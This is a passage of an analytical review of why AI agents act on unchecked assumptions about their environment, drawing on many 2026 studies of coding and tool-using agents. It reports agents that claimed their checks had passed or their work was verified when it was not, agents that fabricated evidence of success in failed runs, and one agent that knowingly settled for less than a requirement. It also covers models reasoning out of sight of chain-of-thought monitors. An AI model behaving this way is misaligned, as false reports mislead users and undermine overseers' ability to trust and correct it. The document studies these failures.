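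The agent, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, always tested something before running code, even when a failed run carried a smaller penalty than a test. Training it on the final reward did not change this. The researchers then added a small program that estimated the probability of each format from the filename. With these estimates, the agent adjusted its testing to the penalties, and its average reward after training rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

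The gain is small, but a simpler puzzle shows more clearly that the agent could use probabilities but lacked them. One of three boxes holds a prize, and each look inside a box multiplies the eventual reward by γ. The best policy is to choose a box as soon as its probability of holding the prize exceeds γ. The agent followed this policy in 23% of puzzles without the probabilities and in 94% with them.

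The same reasoning applies to asking the user a question. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected benefit of a question with the effort of answering it. In four settings, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, this method did at least as well as the best rules the researchers had tuned by hand.

### Where the cost rule fails

The rule treats a probe as an observation with cost c, but some probes change what they observe. For example, a live test of repeated keys might issue a $40 refund. The agent can include that possible refund in c only if it recognizes that the test could cause it.

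Current models often miss such effects, as *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) found using time-travel puzzles. The agent may read records and then go back to change the past, but it cannot change anything it has already seen in a record. In one puzzle, a dance can take place only if a dragon's head was loaded onto a van. A photo taken later has a 70% chance of showing the head still in the hall. An agent with the other necessary information is certain to succeed if it goes back and loads the head without looking at the photo. Looking at the photo first lowers its chance of success to 30%.

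In 30 puzzles with a record of this kind, DeepSeek Flash read the harmful record in 4% of attempts, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56%. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading had no side effects. Zhang then placed the same warning under every record, saying that reading it could make some changes impossible. The rates for these three models fell to 3%, 6% and 1%, and they still read nearly all the records they needed. They could work out the consequences of reading a record but usually did so only when reminded.

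The rule also depends on the agent's estimate of p, which may be poor. When Ding and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B how likely it was to answer factual questions correctly, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adjusting the estimates using earlier questions reduced the gap to 0.029. That adjustment requires a record of which answers were right, which an agent using a new service doesn't have.

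An agent that probes only where it feels unsure will miss its confident mistakes. If E is the set of its false beliefs and C is the subset it is confident about, the share of errors it can find is at most

1 − |C| / |E|.

An agent that checks only the beliefs it is unsure of will find at most four of its ten false beliefs if it is confident in the other six. Song and Cai (2026) derive this limit in *Ask the World Before Acting* and propose choosing which beliefs to check partly by how much the task and the next action depend on each one. They tested the idea with GPT-4o mini in small simulated worlds where every check returned the true value but used up one step.

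In the world of connected tools, an agent that probed at fixed intervals ended with 31% of its beliefs correct. Scoring beliefs by their importance, their connection to the next action, their age and the agent's uncertainty raised the share of correct beliefs to 43%. Dropping uncertainty from the score raised it to 49%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 20.5% to 8.2% because the more accurate beliefs did not make up for the steps used to obtain them.

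An inaccurate p matters less when the possible loss is large and the probe takes little effort. Before a permanent deletion, the agent should search whether it puts the risk at 2% or 0.02%. But an agent that has mistaken an intention for a fact in effect sets p to zero, so under the rule it never probes, however large the possible loss. The rule works only if the agent keeps track of which of its statements are unchecked.

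### Keeping facts apart from aims

Jackson and Zave's labels serve this purpose in documents written by people. According to a University of Washington lecture slide, *Principle of Uniform Mood*, keeping the two moods apart reduces confusion among both writers and readers. The labels are easy to neglect, though, because they seem to make no difference until something fails. Three recent agent designs keep some version of the separation, but only two have experimental results.

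Park's Agentic Problem Frames, which puts the agent in the machine's place in the satisfaction argument, runs in a loop:

1. *Act.* The agent combines a request with manuals, rules and records of earlier work to produce a specification for this occasion, and carries it out.
2. *Verify.* The system reads the resulting state of the environment. Only a result that passes this check counts as new knowledge.
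3. *Refine.* The system adds the new knowledge to what it already has, and the agent uses it in the next round.

Verification has two parts. A *callback*, such as the email receipt for a booking, shows what happened. A *confirmation*, such as the traveler's approval of the itinerary, shows whether the result is what somebody wanted. The confirmation should come from someone other than the agent that did the work.

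Park argues that repeated rounds bring the system closer to meeting R. The argument depends on the checks being sound and the environment changing no faster than the agent learns about it. Manuals also enter the agent's knowledge without passing through the verification step, so an agent could rely on a false manual in the first round and discover the error only from the result. Park illustrates the design with a travel assistant and a supervisor of industrial equipment, but both examples are conceptual, and Park gives no measurements for either.

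Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *OntoAct*, separate knowledge from hypotheses and have tested the result. Before a task, a language model extracts general rules from old records, and a program admits only those that pass its checks. During the task, the model proposes hypotheses, each with a list of conditions that should hold if it is right. The program compares every condition with current readings and marks it true, false or unknown. It then gives the hypothesis a status:

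- *refuted* if any condition is false
- *confirmed* if all of them are true
- *open* in every other case

When a reading is missing, the agent must treat it as unknown and not assume the usual value. It may observe more at any time, but it must have a confirmed hypothesis before taking an action that needs an explanation to justify it, such as a repair. Later evidence can still refute that hypothesis.

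The researchers tested OntoAct in simulated factories that each had one hidden fault. In some tasks, the operating plan assigned one product to a machine, but an inspection showed that the machine was set to make another. An agent can find this fault only if it treats the plan as a statement of what the machine should make and compares it with what the inspection found.

| Factory size | Faults repaired, OntoAct | Faults repaired, next best method | Failed repairs per task, OntoAct | Failed repairs per task, next best method |
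|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.6% | 64.3% | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Medium | 83.3% | 66.7% | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| Large | 90.0% | 65.0% | 1.6 | 17.8 |

All the methods used GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning turned off. With reasoning turned on, OntoAct repaired 97.2% of the faults in medium factories, and with the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra it repaired all of them. OntoAct also completed 132 of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 129 for the best alternative. In Mars, a survival game with altered rules, it had the highest average score but did poorly when the researchers altered three kinds of rule at once.

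These tests compare whole systems, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from marking hypotheses as open. OntoAct also requires people to define in advance what kinds of object and relation exist, and the rules of its test worlds do not change during a task. An outside service can introduce behavior that fits none of the definitions.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a third design, in which a robot uses two programs. "Code as World" records objects, their relations and the progress of the task, along with the observation behind each entry. "Code as Policy" chooses actions and decides how to recover from failures. Suppose the robot has to cook two ingredients and closes the oven with one of them still on the counter. Code as World can record where each ingredient is, so a check can find the mistake even though the robot closed the door as commanded.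 A separate verifier returns a pass, a failure or one of several other verdicts, including "insufficient evidence".

On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, this system succeeded more often overall than XR-1, a model that turns images and instructions directly into movements. It also completed most of the tabletop tasks on a real two-armed robot. The system adds planning and recovery as well as the record of the world, so again the results don't show how much the separation itself helped. The division also doesn't quite match Jackson and Zave's, because the world program contains constraints and tests for whether the task is complete. These are optative, so the program's entries would still need labels.

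*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) recommends a finer division, with separate records for what tools do, how the environment responds and what the user wants. For tools, it suggests replacing ordinary-language descriptions with formal statements of preconditions and effects. The proposal is untested. A formal statement would be easier to check than a sentence, but one simply translated from the manual would have no more evidence behind it.

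### Lookups for agents and judgments for people

The difference between facts and aims also helps an agent decide whom to ask. Pandey, in *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, describes how a Salesforce team learned this while building a tool for designing mobile apps. Its agents had to list their open questions before writing code, and at first they sent nearly all of them to an engineer. Many were questions such as whether a component already existed or which command ran the tests, so the engineer ended up looking things up for the agents.

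The team then divided the questions into two kinds. A *lookup* can be answered from the code, the documentation, the tests or the project's history. A *judgment* requires a decision that evidence can't settle, such as whether a change is allowed to break compatibility with older versions. Agents now answer the lookups and must cite evidence for each answer, while people make the judgments. A second agent checks the plan for invented files and functions.

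On one feature, a button for disconnecting a field from its data, the team had to decide only one question, which was whether fixed text should remain when a user disconnects a field that combines it with data. The team decided to clear everything. This contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the agents revised the requirements and tests before continuing. A second piece of work needed no human decisions. Pandey doesn't compare these cases with projects run in other ways, so they show that the practice can work but not that it reduces errors.

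The division also needs a third option, which is for the agent to test an outside service directly. Documentation counts as evidence in Salesforce's lookups, and relying on it for an outside service can lead back to the second form of the error. Whether the payment company honors repeated keys is a question of fact, but the answer may not be in any file.

Asking a person a question helps only if the answer can resolve the agent's doubt. In the retail tests, the two newest models that Zhao and colleagues tested made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. Ten of these changes followed an answer that could not identify the right customer, such as a name that both customers shared, and none followed an answer that did identify the right customer.

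### Training agents to check

An agent's habits depend partly on what its training rewards. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer based on evidence. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a different reward. In one of its tasks, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so it is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4.

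The training simulator has the puzzle's rules built in, so it can calculate these probabilities after every step. It compares the value of answering now with the expected value of looking again, and rewards the agent for the better choice. Lifting another cup scores about 0. Answering "cup 4" scores about −7, even if the cylinder is there.

The researchers trained three models that handle both images and text, and tested each on three sets of visual puzzles. Performance improved in all nine combinations, by 17.1% on average. Training on the final answer alone made the models worse on average. The share of attempts in which the agent answered with enough evidence rose from 8% to 51% on one set, from 0.4% to 12% on another and from 36% to 74% on the third.

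Before each action, the agent listed the answers it considered possible, and through training the models learned to avoid answering while that list had more than one. When the evidence was insufficient and the agent had listed several answers, the untrained models answered anyway in 3% to 68% of turns. After training, they did so in 0.1% to 2.2%. The models did not get better at interpreting evidence, since their answers were no more accurate than before when they had the same amount of it.

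This method requires a simulator that can list every possible hidden state and rule out those that the evidence contradicts. Nobody can write such a list for a payment company's service, so it is uncertain how far the habit would transfer to tasks that use real tools.

*VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge to decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer's screen, using only the correct verdict for each training example. The judge may probe the computer before answering. Skipping the probe increases both the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one, so the judge has to weigh the risk of error against the reward it would lose by probing, as in the cost rule. Unlike Sin and colleagues' agents, the judge earns the highest reward for a lucky guess, and only the larger penalty for a wrong guess discourages guessing.

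*StateForge* (2026) rewards tool-using agents according to what changed in the environment, regardless of the sequence of calls they used. An agent earns credit for each required change and loses credit for unwanted ones. A false report of success would earn nothing, but an agent that cancelled one of two matching reservations without checking which was the right one would still receive full credit if it happened to guess correctly.

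## Whether this is a distinct kind of error

Probes, stricter searches and readings of the final state all cost time and money. They are worth building into agents only if they catch an error that clearer instructions, more honest models or simply better models would not remove. The case for treating it as a distinct kind of error has four premises:

1. The agent relied on a statement about its environment.
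2. The agent's only support for the statement was what someone intended or expected.
3. An observation that the agent could have made would have corrected the statement.
4. The remedy, which is to make that observation, differs from the remedies for other errors.

Each premise faces a serious objection.

### Reliance that the written reasoning does not show

Much of the evidence about what an agent relied on comes from its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. A model can leave steps out of this text, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that overseeing models by reading it is getting harder. In one test, the institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved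 problems that would take a strong competition-level student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without writing it down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models reason better without writing when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text more accurately. A model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing it down can also assume that a file exists without stating the assumption.

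But what an agent relied on can also be seen in its output. The shop's payment program charges each order once only if the payment company treats repeated requests with the same key as a single charge. Anyone can check this by removing that property from the satisfaction argument, which is the argument that the program meets its requirement. The requirement then no longer follows, whether or not the model ever thought about repeated keys. The record of tool calls also shows whether the agent tested the property by sending two requests with the same key and counting the charges.

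When an agent's reasoning is hidden, an auditor cannot see what the agent used in place of an observation. It may have trusted the documentation, its experience of other payment services, or users' reports about this service in its training data. Those reports would be some evidence, though perhaps about an older version. The auditor can still show that the agent never looked, but often cannot tell which of the five forms the error took.

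### A boundary that moves with the choice of machine

Whether a statement is a specification or a domain property depends on what someone is building. "While the turnstile is locked, no push can occur" is a domain property for the controller's programmer and a specification for the firm that makes the lock. So the error might seem to exist only because of where an analyst drew the system's boundary.

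*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had to make a program called Flipt reject invalid settings for a Redis cache. The model wrote a validate method for those settings and reasoned that the existing loader would call the method "because it has a validate method". But the loader validates only the top-level sections of the settings, so the new method never ran.

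If we count only the new method as the machine, the loader belongs to the environment, and the agent relied on a false domain property. If we count the whole program as the machine, the agent was wrong about whether the program meets its specification. Either way, reading the loader would have corrected the agent.

The boundary affects the repair, because an agent can edit Flipt's loader but not the payment company's service. The objection is right that the labels R, D and S do not identify the error by themselves. The agent's lack of evidence identifies the error, and it is the same wherever the boundary lies.

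### Facts that the agent could not observe in time

Some properties of an environment cannot be checked until the work is finished. *GameSWE* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 150 tasks built from mods, which are add-ons for released games such as Minecraft. An agent could read and edit the mod's code and had documentation of the game's interfaces, but it could not run the game. The researchers then loaded its work into the real game and tested it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 69.0% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 61.0%. Across seven models, 427 of the 617 failed attempts loaded successfully and failed only in the game.

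In a task for the card game Balatro, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote code that added three new cards only if a certain value was a function. In the running game, that value is a table that code can call like a function, so none of the cards appeared. The agent had no way to inspect the value in the game, so it seems harsh to call its guess a mistake.

The third premise excludes such a guess, provided the agent treats it as a guess. The agent could have written code that accepted anything callable, which would have worked in both cases, and could also have told the user what it couldn't test. Instead, in at least 191 of the failed attempts (31%), the agent wrote in its final message that its own checks had passed or that it had verified the work. The checks available to it were syntax checks, text searches and mocks built on its own assumptions.

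Often, though, the agent had access to the information it needed. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents based on seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an account of each run, and two people then identified the error that decided the outcome. In 57.9% of the runs, they judged that the agent had ignored, forgotten or misread available information that would have let it avoid the error. The most common of these errors, found in 30.7% of all runs, was an unverified assumption about the task or the environment.

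In one run, a GPT-5 agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without a message, so the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder and learned of the problem only at step 23, when another command reported that the agent was not in a project. Printing the name of the current folder would have revealed the mistake at step 3.

### Unclear intent

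The fourth premise has several rival explanations, each proposing a different cause and cure. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code is the *intent gap*, a mismatch between what a user wants and what the finished code does. Suppose a user asks for a program to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], without any number that occurred twice. A model will usually write code that returns the first list, and the code will look right even to a user who wanted the second.

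Lahiri's remedy is to turn the request into specifications that a computer can check and confirm them with the user. One system, TiCoder, writes several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is correct. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they correctly judged from 40% to 84%.

Unclear intent is only part of the problem, so asking the user does not always solve it. Asking works for the list of numbers, where no observation of the environment could show what the user wanted. It would not have worked for the payment run, because the shop's intent was clear and its owner did not know how the payment company treats repeated keys.

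Lahiri's definition is still broad enough to cover the payment run, since the shop meant to charge each order once and 30 orders were charged twice. But the remedy would then also require observing the actual charges. A proof that each order has exactly one charge would have to assume that the key protection works. A check during the run would find the duplicates only if it read the payment company's records, which would make it a postcondition check. Lahiri acknowledges that the results so far concern self-contained functions and that real software has side effects and complex dependencies.

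### Settling for less than the requirement

An agent may also know what the task requires and decide to do something else. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, define this with Zave and Jackson's satisfaction argument. Let T be the task description, r one of its requirements, and B the agent's own premises at the moment it decides. The agent *satisfices* if it considers a choice a⁺ but commits to another choice a°, where

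T, a⁺ ⊢ r, but T, a° ⊬ r, and B, a° ⊢ r.

The sign ⊬ means "does not entail". The choice a° meets the requirement only when combined with something in B that the task does not entail. Wang and Zhang call that addition the agent's reason.

In one task, a program converts data into typed objects and records which fields fail to convert. A method had to repair the failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted. The agent first planned to apply new data only to the failed fields. It then chose a design that could overwrite the others and called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". Its program failed two of 69 tests.

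Wang and Zhang's remedy, SatisFix, intervenes just before the agent writes code. It first sends a message, written as if from the task's maintainers, asking where the agent has concluded that it could handle a requirement differently. Later messages state that the maintainers did not write the first one and that the task has not changed, and ask the agent to check each choice against the task and the project's files. On 113 long programming tasks, SatisFix raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average success rate from 44.3% to 50.2%. In a single-run comparison, the agent completed 49.6% of the tasks with SatisFix and 44.2% when simply asked to review its plan for mistakes, a difference of six tasks.

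The table shows the reasons that agents gave and the results on the tasks where GPT-5.6 Luna reconsidered such a choice.

| Agent's reason | Reports, GPT-5.6 Luna | Reports, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Luna's success without SatisFix | Luna's success with SatisFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement can mean something else | 36 | 77 | 49.2% | 53.1% |
| Some cases it covers will not arise | 22 | 95 | 40.8% | 42.1% |
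| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 | 48.7% | 73.7% |
| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 | 39.6% | 50.0% |

Satisficing explains the overwritten fields better than a missing observation does, because the agent had already considered the right design. Satisficing does not explain the payment run, because the agent never considered that repeated keys might fail and so had no such choice to report.

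The two errors overlap in the second row. "Some cases will not arise" is a claim about the environment, and an agent that makes it without evidence both satisfices and commits a grounding failure. SatisFix helped Luna least on those tasks, as expected if rereading the task cannot establish what happens outside it. This is weak evidence, because there were only 19 such tasks and the gain with DeepSeek was small for every reason. Jiang and colleagues' grounding agent, which makes read-only calls before each write, is a more natural remedy for this kind of satisficing.

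### Dishonest reporting

An agent that reports success without checking may simply be lying. If so, it should have evidence of the failure before it reports, and training for honesty would fix the problem. Lying is the better explanation when an agent has seen tests fail and leaves the failures out of its summary.

Dishonesty explains the failure itself less well. Zhao and colleagues found that agents backed up a claim of success with fabricated evidence in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of those runs, the fabrication began at or after the point from which the run never recovered. The decisive error typically came much earlier, at a median of step 7. An honest agent would have told the user sooner, which matters a great deal, but it would still have built the website in the wrong folder.

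A truthful report can also give a false impression. If a modding agent reports that its tests against mocks passed, and they did, it has not lied, even if the mod fails in the game.

### Lack of ability

The remaining alternative explanation is that weak models make mistakes of all kinds and stronger ones will make fewer. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) gives this considerable support. It compares 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 programming tasks. Among agents built on one framework, SWE-agent, the share of tasks solved varied by 51.5 percentage points depending on the model. Among agents using Claude 4 Sonnet, it varied by only 3.8 points depending on the framework.

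Agents that read more before their first edit solved more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.68. This may be because stronger models tend to read more, not because reading more helps, since each agent waited about as long before its first edit on simple tasks as on complex ones.

Limited ability also explains some failures better than missing facts do. None of the agents solved any of 12 tasks that needed ten or fewer changed lines and that people had rated as less than an hour's work. The best agents found the right file in all 12, but in 10 they misjudged where or how far to change the design. One bug in matplotlib, a program for drawing charts, doubled a figure's resolution each time someone saved and reloaded it. The agent understood the doubling, and another look at the code would probably not have helped. It tried to prevent the doubling in the code for displaying figures, but the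 correct three-line fix was to save the original value.

If limited ability caused all of agents' errors, every kind of error should decline together as models improve. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify sessions between developers and coding agents at Meta. Agents failed to follow instructions in 18.7% of sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.2% with Claude Opus 4.5, while repeated failures in calling tools stayed at about 11%. This is weak evidence that grounding failures persist, because the models are a year old and a tool call can fail for reasons other than a false belief about the tool.

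*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examines agents that build on their own unverified work. After one undetected mistake, the failure rate on the next request rose by an average of 18 percentage points, partly because the later requests were harder. Stronger models tended to fail less often on verified code, but building on unverified work raised the failure rate by about the same amount for all the models. The mistakes included ordinary programming errors, so this result too is only indirect evidence about false beliefs about the environment.

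Even a much more capable agent would have to test the payment company's key protection. Stronger models may well test more often, as the newest ones did when they opened the second reservation for Sophia Silva. If so, greater ability removes the error by leading models to test, and the two explanations don't really conflict.

### Faulty claims in agents' reasoning

The most direct comparison between mistakes about the environment and mistakes about the task comes from the October 2026 study that includes the Flipt case. Wang and colleagues ran four models on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real changes to software projects. They chose DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B because these models expose their full chain of thought, which commercial models usually hide. The study had four steps:

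1. GPT-5.6 Luna extracted every claim about the task that someone could check, 76,537 in all, or 191 per run.
2. An agent based on the same model tested each claim against the task description, the original code and the documentation of libraries. It could run code but did not see the finished patch or the test results.
3. For each of the 188 failed runs, a researcher worked out an edit that would repair the patch, then searched the reasoning for false claims that had led to the defects.
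4. The researchers replayed each such run up to the moment of submission, corrected one false claim in a message, and let the agent revise its work.

The checking agent refuted 11.2% of the claims. People confirmed 86.3% of a sample of those refutations, so at least 9.6% of all the claims were false.

| Subject of the claim | Share of all claims | Share refuted | Claims behind a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
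| How the existing code or a library behaves | 43.9% | 13.5% | 69 |
| What the task requires | 31.9% | 5.5% | 61 |
| Whether a proposed fix will work | 22.0% | 14.7% | 50 |

The remaining claims, about where the existing code falls short, account for two more defects.

Agents were wrong about existing code more than twice as often as they were wrong about requirements, which suggests that unclear intent was not the main problem. Most of the errors about existing code misstated what the code does, while two-thirds of the errors about requirements concerned scope, such as applying a rule to too many or too few cases. Running the code would expose the misstatements about its behavior, and rereading the task would expose many of the errors about requirements.

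The last column is less favorable to the argument, because a third of the 182 claims behind defects concerned requirements. A rough calculation from the table suggests that false claims about requirements were about three times as likely to be behind a defect as false claims about existing code. SWE-bench Pro also spells out the required behavior in detail, so misunderstandings of intent are probably more common in ordinary work. The study therefore gives reason to treat missing facts and unclear intent separately, but not to rank missing facts higher as a cause of failure.

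The line between misreading a requirement and being wrong about the existing code is not always clear. In a task for NodeBB, a forum program, the agent had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. It asked itself whether the tag comparison should be case-sensitive and answered, "Probably exact." But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED". Wang and colleagues count this as a misread requirement, although the fact that would have corrected it was in the existing code.

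The researchers also did not record why an agent believed each false claim. Some false claims about code came from a name or a convention, as in the Flipt case, but in other cases the agent may have read the relevant lines and misunderstood them. The 13.5% therefore does not measure how often the error defined here occurs.

The evidence for the ability explanation is mixed. Both newer models solved many more tasks than their predecessors, but the share of refuted claims fell only for DeepSeek, from 13.3% to 10.1%. For Qwen, it rose from 9.8% to 12.0%. Most of that rise came from a shift in what the claims were about, with Qwen3.8 making far more claims about existing code. In 61 of the failed runs, the researchers found no false claim behind the defects. One agent compiled its new file successfully but then made an execution error, submitting a handwritten patch that gave the wrong number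 of lines and cut the file short.

In the replays, correcting a claim led the agent to fix the linked defect in 162 of 182 cases (89.0%). Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that the claims caused the defects. But each correction also told the agent what the correct behavior was, which could have led to the fix even if the claim hadn't caused the defect. The researchers report no comparison with messages that pointed out the defect without mentioning the claim, which would have tested this. The replays do show that the agents could write the correct code once they had the fact. Correcting every such claim turned only 22 of the 188 failures into successes, because many patches had other defects.

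### The same error among people

Skilled people also make mistakes because they don't know a fact about the environment, which is another reason to doubt that ability alone will remove the error. Shen and colleagues made some of their repair tasks by undoing a fix in a mod's history, and they found other faults in published mods. Unlike the agents, the people who wrote those mods could run the game, but they still made the mistakes. The histories do not show how many of these mistakes came from a false belief about the game.

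The loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 is a clearer example. A contractor's program calculated the effect of each thruster firing and wrote the results to a file for the navigators. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program used pound-force seconds. The navigators' software read the numbers as newton-seconds and so underestimated each effect by a factor of about 4.45. The spacecraft approached Mars too low, and NASA lost contact with it.

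The specification was clear about the units, and nobody had chosen to accept other units or hidden the problem. The contractor's program was faulty, but the navigators' mistake was to assume that the file contained what the specification said it should. Comparing the file with one firing of known strength would have exposed the wrong units.
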